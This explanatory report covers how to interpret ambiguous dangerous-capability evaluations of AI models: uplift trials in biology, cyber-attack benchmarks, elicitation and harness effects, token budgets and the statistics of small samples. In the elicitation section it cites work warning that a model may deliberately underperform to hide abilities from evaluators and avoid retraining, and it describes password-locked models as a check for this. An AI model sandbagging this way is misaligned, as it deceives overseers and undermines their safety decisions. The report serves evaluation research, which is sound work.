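# Ambiguous results in dangerous-capability evaluations: finding out whether they are real and deciding what to do

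## What these evaluations measure and what makes a result ambiguous

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Most of these tests concern biological and chemical weapons or breaking into computer networks, and most of the models tested are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers run the tests before they release a model. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute run their own, as do universities and non-profit groups. The results help inform decisions about who may use a model and which safeguards it must have.

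Often the findings do not settle whether a model has a dangerous capability. A model may break into a test network only when it has an enormous computing budget, or novices may do slightly better with a chatbot than without one, but by a margin that could be due to chance. The evaluator then has to find out whether the effect is real and decide what to do in the meantime.

### Two kinds of test

In the simpler kind of test, the model works alone. Evaluators give it a task and software to act with, and a program or another model checks the outcome. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) reports results on 71 "capture-the-flag" problems, in which the solver must break into a deliberately weakened system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Each model had five tries at each problem and a limit of 50 million tokens (words or fragments of words)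 per try. This limit, called the token budget, is a common measure of computing effort.

Assessments that rely mostly on automated benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) take only days, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. But these assessments leave out the human attacker whom most misuse scenarios assume.

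The other kind of test puts people back in. Some participants attempt a task with a model and others attempt it without, and the improvement is the uplift. If chance decides who gets the model, the study is an uplift trial. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a simple measure, the uplift ratio:

U = performance with the model ÷ performance without it

A ratio of 1 means no uplift, and a ratio of 5 means people do five times as well with help. If nobody succeeds unaided, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a sign of a wholly new capability. This sign is unreliable when the unaided group is small. If one person in five can do the task unaided, nobody in a group of ten will succeed about 11% of the time.

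They also recommend testing the model by itself on the same tasks, since a person who seems to be helped by a model may only be copying its answers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had several models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based problems. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, the assisted novices averaged 0.42 and the models alone 0.61, so the novices fell well short of what the models could do. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, the assisted novices scored 0.28 and the best model alone 0.21. A few participants had found questions from both sets online, which makes the second result less impressive. A model's solo score is therefore a poor estimate of what people will achieve with it, and can be too high or too low.

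### Why developers use thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of capability at which a developer or regulator has said stronger safeguards are required. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers name in advance the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards, such as giving significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make a biological weapon. The evaluation is then meant to find out whether the model has the capability.

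One good reason to set thresholds early is that safeguards cost money and annoy customers, so a company with a finished model has a strong incentive to interpret doubtful evidence in its own favor. Thresholds also help evaluators decide where to spend their effort. A model that scores below an older one already judged safe may need no further study, while a model close to the threshold may justify a slow and expensive simulation with human participants.

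The difficulty is that a threshold calls for a yes or a no, and evaluations produce success rates, under particular conditions, with error attached.

### Four ambiguous patterns

Sometimes a capability appears only at a high dose. Dose is how much the model is used, measured in tokens or attempts when it works alone and in prompts or hours when a person uses it. On the capture-the-flag problems, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving as they reached the 50-million-token ceiling, so the results don't show the models' maximum performance. It is also unclear which dose should count, since performance at high doses indicates what a well-funded attacker could do and performance at low doses indicates what almost anybody could do. Among human participants, the equivalent is a benefit that appears only in the heaviest users.

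A capability can also appear in one domain, subgroup or test set-up but not in similar ones. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) describes security tests in which a larger budget raised success on Cybench, a set of offensive hacking problems, but did not meaningfully raise it on BOTS v1, a benchmark of defensive work. Zhang and colleagues saw gains on seven of their eight problem sets. The exception was a long virology task, on which novices without models did about as well as novices with them (0.58 against 0.53). The participants already had the published paper the task was based on, and the researchers suspect that this turned a search problem into a reading problem. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions. The missing uplift could therefore reflect a limit of the models or a peculiarity of that test.

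A null result with a wide interval is also ambiguous. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) found that 5.2% of novices with models and 6.6% of novices without them completed a sequence of laboratory tasks, a ratio of 0.79 with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is consistent with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. An earlier laboratory pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), was too small to yield a significant result, according to its summary.

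Finally, two tests can disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that novices' accuracy was about 5% without models and over 17% with them, while Hong and colleagues found no gain in completed laboratory work. Both studies tested novices with many of the same models, so differences between the models are unlikely to explain the disagreement. The tasks are a more likely explanation, because answering a hard virology question differs from keeping cells alive for weeks. Both results could be correct, and an evaluator would still have to decide which task is closer to the harm they are worried about.

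### Existence claims and effect claims

Many disputes over such results confuse two claims that need different evidence. One is an existence claim, that the model can do the task at all. A single success proves it, provided somebody has ruled out a scoring mistake, a leaked answer or a hint from the staff. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes demonstrated successes as a lower bound on capability. Failures don't give a matching upper bound, because better prompts, tools or training might let the same model succeed.

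A rate claim is about how often a model succeeds, and an effect claim is about how much people's achievements change when they have access to the model. One success is very little evidence for either. For models working alone, McFadyen and colleagues measure whether a model can do a task separately from how often it succeeds. "Reach" is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate runs, and "reliability" is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks within reach. An existence claim needs only one success, but requiring two screens out flukes.

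When an evaluation tests people using a model, measuring the model's effect requires a comparison group. A novice who finishes a laboratory procedure with a chatbot open might have finished it without one. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, five of the 76 people who had only the internet finished the laboratory sequence.

The evidence needed to show that a model has crossed a threshold depends on how the threshold is worded. "The model can carry out an intrusion without human help" is an existence claim, so a single verified run can establish it. If the threshold is instead "the model significantly helps novices", that is an effect claim, and evaluators need some idea of how novices do without the model, however many alarming transcripts they have.

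### The statistics in one example

Suppose 100 novices attempt a task, and half of them, chosen at random, can use a model. Ten of the 50 with the model succeed (20%), compared with five of the 50 without it (10%).

If one group succeeds in 10 of 50 attempts and another in 5 of 50, the risk ratio is one success rate divided by the other, or 2. The odds ratio compares successes with failures in each group. The odds are 10 to 40 (0.25) and 5 to 45 (0.11), so the odds ratio is 2.25. The two measures are close when success is rare and differ more when it is common. Success rates of 80% and 40% also have a risk ratio of 2, but an odds ratio of 6. Reading an odds ratio as a risk ratio can therefore make an effect look larger than it is. Zhang and colleagues describe assisted novices as 4.16 times more accurate, but the interval they give for that figure is for an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from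 about 5% to just over 17%, which is a risk ratio of roughly 3.4.

If the trial were repeated with another 100 novices, it probably would not produce exactly ten successes in one group and five in the other. This variation is random error, and a confidence interval shows how large it is. In the example, the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from about 0.7 to 5.4. Strictly, if researchers repeated the whole trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true ratio. More loosely, the interval contains the effects that are reasonably compatible with the data.

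The P value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the model made no difference. Counting only gaps in the model's favour, it is about 0.13 here. Researchers conventionally call a result "statistically significant" when P is below 0.05, so this one does not qualify. The best single estimate from the data is still that the model doubled success, so it would be careless to report that the model gave no uplift.

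A P value of 0.13 also does not mean there is a 13% chance that the model is useless. Such a statement needs a Bayesian analysis, which starts from an explicit prior belief and updates it on the data. The result is a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with 95% probability, given the prior and the assumptions of the analysis. An analyst who began by treating every success rate as equally likely in both groups would finish about 91% sure that the model helps, so the same 15 successes are decent evidence of uplift even though they are "not significant".

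Anyone who acts on such numbers can raise a false alarm by treating a harmless model as dangerous, or miss a danger by treating a dangerous model as harmless. The conventional 0.05 significance threshold limits false alarms to about one in twenty when the model has no effect. A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a stated size if that effect exists, so higher power means fewer missed dangers. If the model raises the success rate from 10% to 20%, a trial with 50 people in each group will find a statistically significant difference less than half the time.

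Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety research should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science, because a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. They want at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and an equivalence test whenever a result is not significant. In this test, researchers state in advance the largest effect they would tolerate, then check whether the data rule out anything bigger. If the limit in the example were a threefold rise, the trial could not rule it out. Vaccaro and colleagues mention a fivefold ratio as an example, but a team that adopted it would be accepting in advance that it might overlook a doubling.

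All of these tools deal with random error. Bias is an error that pushes the result in the same direction every time, and a larger sample does not remove it. If some of the people assigned to work without a model secretly use one, the measured gap will shrink, and a trial of 10,000 people would still give the wrong answer, with a very narrow confidence interval.

### From true capability to observed result

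An observed result is true capability filtered through elicitation, scoring, sampling and the choice of users. For a model working alone, a little algebra shows how much the filters can remove. Let p be the success rate that a skilled operator with good tools could get from the model, and e the fraction of that rate which the test draws out. Let s be the chance that the scorer recognises a genuine success, and f the chance that it takes a failure for a success. The success rate that the evaluators should expect to record is

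r = e × p × s + (1 − e × p) × f

With p at 50%, e at 40%, s at 90% and f at 2%, the recorded rate is just under 20%. At that rate, an evaluator who made only five runs would record no successes about a third of the time, and a model that could succeed half the time would look incapable.

Elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, training and effort used to draw a capability out, can matter even more than it does in these invented numbers. Barnett and Thiergart describe a 2024 case in which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, exploited 5% of the software flaws in a test. With a better scaffold (the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated turns), the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. Scoring can also change a result. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues re-scored one step of the laboratory trial from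 participants' notebooks, and the number of people counted as getting it right fell from 56 to 33.

The choice of users is harder to put into a formula because p varies from person to person. One person may get a correct protocol out of a model while another gives up after two vague replies. When people also choose how much to use the model, the heaviest users may be the most skilled or persistent, and they might have done well anyway. Skill is then a confounder, a factor that affects both how much people use the model and how well they do, so success could rise with hours of use even if the model contributed nothing.

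## Elicitation: how much of the model's ability the test draws out

A test score depends on the model and on everything the evaluators put around it: the wording of the prompt, the tools, the scaffold, the token limit and sometimes a person working with the model. Changing any of these can change the score even though the model stays the same. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites research in which better elicitation improved performance about as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training. A team that elicits badly may in effect be reporting on a much weaker model than the one it has.

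### How a test understates a capability

Refusals are the easiest cause to spot. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, so a test that counts every refusal as a failure partly measures the safeguard. When Zhang and colleagues gave four models the long virology task, two refused most or all of the prompts. Scoring these refusals as zero lowered the average for models working alone, so that average is a poor guide to what someone who got past the refusals could obtain.

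*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, recommends testing a model both with and without its safeguards. Testing only the version without safeguards isn't enough, because the extra training that removes refusals may also damage ability. It cites two evaluations in which OpenAI's o1 model scored higher with its safeguards than without them.

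Other failures come from weak prompts and faulty software. METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calls a failure "spurious" if a small fix would remove it on nearly every task. For example, a bug may cut off the end of the instructions. The model may claim that it cannot use the internet when it can, or do half the task and suggest that someone else finish it. It may also submit an answer without checking it, even with most of its token budget left.

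Sometimes a single setting causes a poor result. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem at length before answering. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited published evaluations in medicine, law, coding, education and science. Of the full-text papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% disclosed whether it was on. Readers of the other papers cannot tell whether a poor result came from the model's limited ability or from reasoning mode being off.

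Missing tools can also lower a model's score. A model that cannot run code has to work out in words what a short program would calculate, and on a long task a poor scaffold may lose the record of earlier steps. Tight compute limits have a similar effect, and AISI reported in 2026 that raising them changes measured capability.

Small losses of this kind compound, even when no single choice looks careless. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if each of nine aspects of a set-up preserves 95% of the model's performance, 63% remains overall, and if each preserves 90%, only 39% remains. They acknowledge that treating the losses as independent is a simplification.

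All of these are accidents, but a model may also underperform deliberately. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) warns that a model that recognises an elicitation attempt may conceal its abilities to avoid retraining or extra safeguards. Like any bias, this one does not shrink with more sampling. METR suggests testing the whole elicitation procedure on a "password-locked" model, one trained to act less capable unless the prompt contains a password. A good procedure should recover the full score without the password.

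### How a test overstates a capability

A prompt can contain hints that no attacker would have. McCaslin and colleagues note that multiple-choice options narrow the possible answers and may contain patterns that point a model towards the right one. One of Zhang and colleagues' human participants, working without a model, wrote that they had concentrated on the answer choices instead of the scenario to eliminate the wrong ones. OpenAI rewrote a set of multiple-choice questions on laboratory protocols as open-answer questions to make the test harder and more realistic. But an open format is not always harder. Some test designers have found that models do worse when they must pick every correct statement from a list than when they can write freely.

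The model may also have seen the answers in training. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier audit of 255 studies of ChatGPT, which found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark samples to the models within a year. Exposure does not prove that a model learned the answers, and METR warns against treating a high score as sufficient evidence of memorisation. Better evidence of memorisation would be long verbatim passages from a known solution, or a high score from a model whose reasoning on the task was poor. It is also suspicious if the model writes a working program on its first attempt at a task that normally takes several rounds of debugging.

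A model's score on expert-written questions is most informative about what the model could do for an expert. A virologist who writes a question about a failed experiment has already noticed the failure and decided which details matter. A novice might not notice the failure, or might leave out a detail the model needs to diagnose it. AISI observes that malicious actors vary in their expertise at writing effective prompts and assessing the output.

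One test can contain errors in both directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel. A model that has a poor scaffold and has seen leaked answers could score too high or too low.

### What novices got out of the models

Zhang and colleagues compared assisted novices, unassisted novices and models alone in a study with 57 participants. Ten, mostly from subjects such as English, psychology and film, worked through question sets over two months. The other 47 had a science or engineering background and some programming experience, and typically did one long coding task each.

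The ten participants alternated between working with models and without them, so each person served as their own comparison. For the coding tasks, the researchers instead randomly assigned each person to one condition. Assisted participants could use several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4. Unassisted participants had ordinary web search with its AI features turned off.

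| Task set | Subject | Tasks | Time limit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Form Virology | A virology design problem in six parts | 1 | 13 hours |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | Coding problems, some involving simulated laboratory equipment | 3 | 5 hours |
| World Class Biology | Research questions with short written answers | 20 | 6 hours |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 60 | 1.5 hours |
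| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical problems in work with pathogens | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Basic laboratory techniques | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | Practical research skills | 28 | 1.5 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 18 | 4 hours |

The overall odds ratio was 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but the gain varied widely between tasks. With assistance, average scores rose from 0.051 to 0.277 on the Virology Capabilities Test and from 0.104 to 0.413 on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. On one coding task they rose from 0.167 to 0.778, while on another nobody in either group scored any points. Assisted participants tended to improve the longer they worked on a question, and unassisted participants mostly did not, so a test that allows the model only one reply would miss part of the benefit.

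The study has some weaknesses. Ten people did all the work on six of the eight sets, and they switched conditions in a fixed order instead of at random. Participants knew when they had a model, which may have affected how hard they tried. They also reported their own backgrounds, and one supposed novice mentioned drawing on past laboratory work. These problems could have changed the size of the gain but are unlikely to explain a fivefold difference on the Virology Capabilities Test.

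On four sets the researchers could also compare the novices with experts who had used the internet but no models. Assisted novices beat the experts on three, including the Virology Capabilities Test (0.277 against 0.222) and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (0.413 against 0.310). They scored lower than the experts on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (0.253 against 0.325). But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90, so some of the novices' advantage may have come from the extra time.

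As on LAB-Bench, assisted novices did worse than models alone on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, scoring 0.253 to the models' 0.492. The novices could have scored much higher by choosing a good model and submitting its answers unchanged.

Refusals probably explain little of this gap, because 89.6% of assisted participants gave no indication of difficulty in getting past safeguards, although the absence of such complaints in their notes is weak evidence. The choice of model may explain part of it, since the novices had several available and no way of knowing which was best. Misplaced doubt is another likely cause. About 83% of assisted participants tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. A person who checks a correct answer against a paper they only half understand can easily abandon the answer.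 Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, but this is only a correlation, and deference helps only when the model is usually right.

Untrained users therefore often draw out only part of a model's ability. The assisted novices scored about half as high as the models alone on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and about 70% as high on LAB-Bench. Those fractions could rise as people get more practice, so an uplift result from untrained users may go out of date even if the model stays the same. An evaluator worried about a determined person who has spent months learning to use these tools should train some participants before the trial starts.

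The same study may also overstate what novices could achieve in practice, because it gave them the questions. Participants in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had to notice their own problems and describe them to the model. This may be one reason the trial found no gain in completed laboratory work.

### One model, two harnesses

The puzzle-game benchmark ARC-AGI-3 shows clearly how much the set-up alone can change a model's score. The model has to work out each game's rules and goal without instructions. ARC-AGI-3 is not a dangerous-capability evaluation, but the set-up could affect scores in the same way on any long task that a model performs alone.

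In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize attributes the difference to the harness, its word for a scaffold. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

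The two headline scores also used different levels of reasoning effort, but the gap is just as striking when the effort is the same:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At high effort, the run on the Provider Adapter got the better result and cost $18,817, while the run on the Standard harness cost $40,705. Poor elicitation is therefore not always caused by spending too little.

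OpenAI had found the cause two months earlier with an older model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, which surprised the company because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. Its researchers looked through the model's attempts and saw that it spent a long time on each move but made little progress. They found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra support its diagnosis.

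That interest is also why OpenAI looked for a fault, since a low score on a puzzle benchmark is embarrassing. But a low score on a bioweapons test lets a company release its model with fewer restrictions. A similar fault there might go unnoticed because nobody at the company had a reason to doubt the result.

Differences between harnesses can also distort comparisons between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which was still far ahead of Sol, but much of the reported gap came from the difference in harnesses.

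The Standard harness is reasonable for comparing companies' models under equal conditions. The higher score is more relevant for deciding whether a model is dangerous, because an attacker with access to the model could probably use the developer's recommended settings too.

### Telling a capability limit from an elicitation failure

The first step is to read the transcripts of failed runs. METR recommends dividing the tasks into a practice set, on which evaluators may improve their prompts and scaffold, and a held-out test set. If a failure is spurious, evaluators fix the cause and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. If the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea and there is no obvious remedy, they try to improve its performance on the practice set but let such failures on the test set stand.

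Some failures fall in between. For example, a model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to hurry could cause mistakes on other tasks. METR allows evaluators either to fix such failures during the test or to make a reasonable attempt to fix them on the practice tasks and accept any that remain.

Sorting failures into real and spurious depends on judgement, and METR warns that evaluators will overestimate a model's ability if they treat real failures as spurious. METR also described its 2024 guidelines as reasoned guesses, because it had not yet confirmed by experiment that the types of failure behave as expected.

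A more objective check is to change one condition at a time. The evaluators set a baseline, add a tool or rewrite the prompt, and run the same tasks again. If the score rises sharply, the earlier result was at least partly an elicitation failure. Under AISI's protocol, researchers likewise choose a suitable baseline, run a pilot study, and report the changes that did not help as well as those that did.

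Evaluators can easily break this rule by accident. McCaslin and colleagues give an example table for reports, with invented numbers, in which a better scaffold raises the average score from 47.3% to 52.6%. In the next row the score is 63.7%, but the evaluators have both extended the resource limit and started taking the best of five answers, so a reader cannot tell which change helped. Taking the best of several answers, or the best of many set-ups, also favours lucky results.

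Changing one condition at a time can miss how settings interact, as the Astra results show. Raising the reasoning effort from low to maximum added 45 points on the Standard harness but less than one point on the Provider Adapter, partly because the score there was already close to 100%. A team that tested reasoning effort on only one harness would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. Evaluators should therefore also test combinations of the two or three settings most likely to matter. OpenAI switched on both of its settings together, so its result shows that the pair worked but not how much each setting contributed.

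Evaluators should also include tasks that the model is known to solve. METR expects success to be close to 100% on the easiest tasks and to fall towards zero on the hardest, so a low score on easy tasks suggests that something is wrong with the set-up. A model that normally solves a task 95% of the time would fail four or more runs out of ten by chance in only about one set of ten in a thousand, so four failures would justify stopping to look for a fault. METR also recommends running the whole procedure on an older, familiar model to see whether it scores about as expected. These checks can reveal a broken test, but passing them does not prove that the elicitation was good enough for the hardest tasks.

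Lastly, evaluators should report how hard they tried to draw out the model's ability. McCaslin and colleagues ask for the prompts, tools, scaffold, sampling method, token limits, any extra training and the number of questions the model refused. If the evaluators tried to get past safeguards, they should also report how much effort that took, for example in hours. A failure to get the model to do a task is much stronger evidence after six weeks of work by specialists than after an afternoon.

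How much elicitation effort is enough depends on the attacker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework, which bases the resources for elicitation on those available to the people the developer is worried about. The reviewers still wanted the developer to state what resources it assumed those people had. METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and it recommends that another team later try to do so. If the second team succeeds quickly, the first had not found the model's limit.

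## Capabilities that appear only with large budgets or many attempts

A model with good prompts and tools can still fail a test because the evaluators stopped it too soon or let it try only once. It can sometimes succeed when they raise those limits. The evaluators then have to decide whether a success that took 70 million tokens, or came on the fortieth attempt, counts as a dangerous capability. That depends on how quickly success grows with effort and on whether an attacker could make the same effort.

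### The cumulative success curve

Instead of reporting one score at one token budget, evaluators can draw a cumulative success curve. For each run, they note how many tokens the model had used when it first solved the task. The height of the curve at a budget of t tokens is then

S(t) = runs solved within t tokens ÷ all runs

Suppose a model makes ten runs at a task. It succeeds in three of them, after 1 million, 4 million and 20 million tokens, and fails in the other seven. Its success rate rises to 10% at a budget of 1 million tokens per run, 20% at 4 million and 30% at 20 million. An evaluator who stopped every run at 2 million tokens would have reported 10%.

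A run that solves a task within one budget also counts as solved at every larger budget, so the curve of success rate against budget can never fall. The finding that success "rises with the budget" is therefore partly a product of the arithmetic, and it matters more how steeply the curve rises and whether it levels off. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. Going from 25 to 50 million tokens therefore adds only about as much as going from 1 to 2 million. Still, the models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

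Low token limits hide a model's ability to do the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that, in security and software work, a model needs roughly thousands of tokens for a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. AISI also estimates a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this estimate from about 2 hours to about 14. The longest task in the set used in an earlier AISI post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, was 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation. AISI still uses the low limit for some purposes because it makes old and new models comparable, but acknowledges that it understates what the models can do.

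### Many attempts at the same task

Evaluators can also give a model more attempts instead of longer ones. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. A model that almost always fails can therefore still be dangerous if someone can make hundreds of attempts.

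The formula is wrong when the same obstacle can block every attempt. Suppose a model succeeds 2% of the time if the target runs one version of a program and never if it runs another, and the two versions are equally likely. The average success rate is still 1%, but 300 attempts at one target give only about a 50% chance of success, because half of targets run the version on which the model never succeeds.

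When tasks differ in difficulty, putting the average success rate p into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k also overestimates the share of tasks a model will solve in k attempts each. For example, a model that succeeds in 10% of its runs overall would solve about 88% of the tasks in 20 attempts each if every task had a 10% success rate, but only 10% of them if it always solved one task in ten and never solved the others. Evaluators therefore need enough runs on each task to estimate its success rate separately.

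A model that remembers why its last attempt failed may also do better on the next, in which case the formula gives too low an answer. Against a real target, a failed break-in can alert the defenders and prevent a second try. Attackers who don't care which company they break into can avoid this problem by trying once at each of 300 companies.

Repeated attempts also give the scorer more chances to make a mistake. A scorer that accepts one wrong answer in a hundred has a 63% chance of accepting at least one if it grades 100 wrong answers. McFadyen and colleagues checked the automated grader they used for Humanity's Last Exam and found one false success among 2,186 wrong answers. At that rate, false successes would add at most about 0.5 percentage points to the measured success rate over ten attempts and about 5 over a hundred.

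### What larger budgets bought on seven benchmarks

The capture-the-flag results described earlier come from a larger study in which McFadyen and colleagues examined 12 models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, on seven benchmarks. They tested six models on the five benchmarks outside security. For the two security benchmarks, they reused AISI data, which covered ten models on one and five on the other.

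On the five main benchmarks, each model did ten runs of every task. In five of those runs, the researchers told the model after each answer whether it was right (or, on the medical benchmark, how many points it had earned). In the other five, they told it only that they had saved the answer. A model could submit up to 999 answers, but the run ended if it gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. When the conversation grew past 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the older part with a summary so that the model could keep working. On the security benchmarks, each model did five runs of every task, and the researchers always told it whether it had succeeded.

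The researchers describe their budgets as 10 to 1,000 times the usual defaults. Published limits vary, though, and the gains below are measured from the highest of them.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual limit (tokens) | Study's limit | Average gain | Models still improving at the study's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks done by typed commands | Up to 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 points | All six |
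| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16M | 30M | 0.3 points | Three of six |
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1M | 10M | 11.7 points | Mostly the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 points | One of six without feedback, two with it |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 points | None |
| Capture-the-flag | Isolated hacking problems | 2.5M to 50M | 50M | Not calculated | All ten |
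| The Last Ones | A simulated network attack | 10M to 100M | 100M | Not calculated | Three of five |

Every model in the TerminalBench row was still improving, yet the extra tokens raised scores very little, because the bar for "still improving" was low. McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as flat only if it was rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, or less than 0.3 points over the last doubling of the budget. On FrontierMath, a model made only 60 runs with feedback and 60 without, so a single success in the second half of the budget was enough to count as continued improvement.

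The measured gain also depends on the starting budget. AISI reports that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% when the budget went from 1 to 10 million tokens. Most of that rise came at budgets below the generous published limits, so it does not appear in the table. An evaluator who used a 1-million-token limit would have missed the rise.

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely from model to model. FrontierMath also had only 12 tasks, some of which the newer models may have seen in training. On those tasks, the two oldest models levelled off early as the token limit rose, while most of the newer ones kept improving. A low limit can therefore hide more of a new model's ability than of an old one's. A new model that scores no higher than an older, safe one at 1 million tokens could still score higher at 10 million, so clearing it based on the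 first result could be a mistake.

### Why a flat curve may not show a limit

A curve of performance against token budget may level off because the model can do no better, or because another limit stopped the runs. Suppose a test allows 50 turns, where in each turn the model acts once and sees the result, and the model uses about 20,000 tokens per turn. Every run will end by about 1 million tokens, so the curve will be flat beyond that point even if the model could have done better with more turns. Time limits have the same effect. Published SWE-Bench Pro tests stop the model after 50 to 250 turns, and half of the TerminalBench tasks have time limits of 15 minutes or less.

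Memory limits are harder to spot because the run continues. A model that keeps losing its earlier work, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on ARC-AGI-3, may use up its budget without making further progress.

Evaluators can check for these problems by recording why each run ended. McFadyen and colleagues did this and found that, without feedback, every HealthBench run and 94% of FrontierMath runs ended because the model kept repeating an answer. None of those HealthBench runs reached the 10-million-token limit. The flat HealthBench curve therefore shows that these models soon ran out of new answers within a single conversation, not that they worked productively through 10 million tokens and failed.

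Starting a task over might lead a model to a different answer. McFadyen and colleagues tested this by comparing one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. On HealthBench, where they treated an above-median score as a success, the average success rate rose from 50% with one long run to 78% with ten short ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, it rose from 42% to 61%. The gains were only about 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro and 6 on TerminalBench, where a short run often ends before the model has made any real progress.

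The HealthBench gain is probably somewhat inflated, because counting the best of ten runs favours answers that the grader, a language model with noisy scores, happened to score too generously. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the grader's errors cancel out because they were about as often too low as too high, but that would apply to an average of the runs rather than the best one.

If a curve is still rising at the largest budget, as the capture-the-flag curves were, the final score is a lower bound on what the same set-up would achieve with more tokens. AISI is working on ways to forecast the results of large-budget runs from smaller ones, and on defining a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether a model has stopped solving new tasks.

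### A simulated attack on a company network

Capture-the-flag problems test one skill at a time. To test a whole attack, AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines in which the model must complete 32 steps to take full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens.

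AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the first complete attacks. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. According to AISI, a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) had earlier reported 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5.

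Ten runs are enough to show that these models can complete the attack, but too few to rank them. Three successes in 10 runs are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. Even the improvement from 3 to 6 successes could be due to chance, though the later Mythos Preview also completed a second simulated network that the earlier one had failed to complete.

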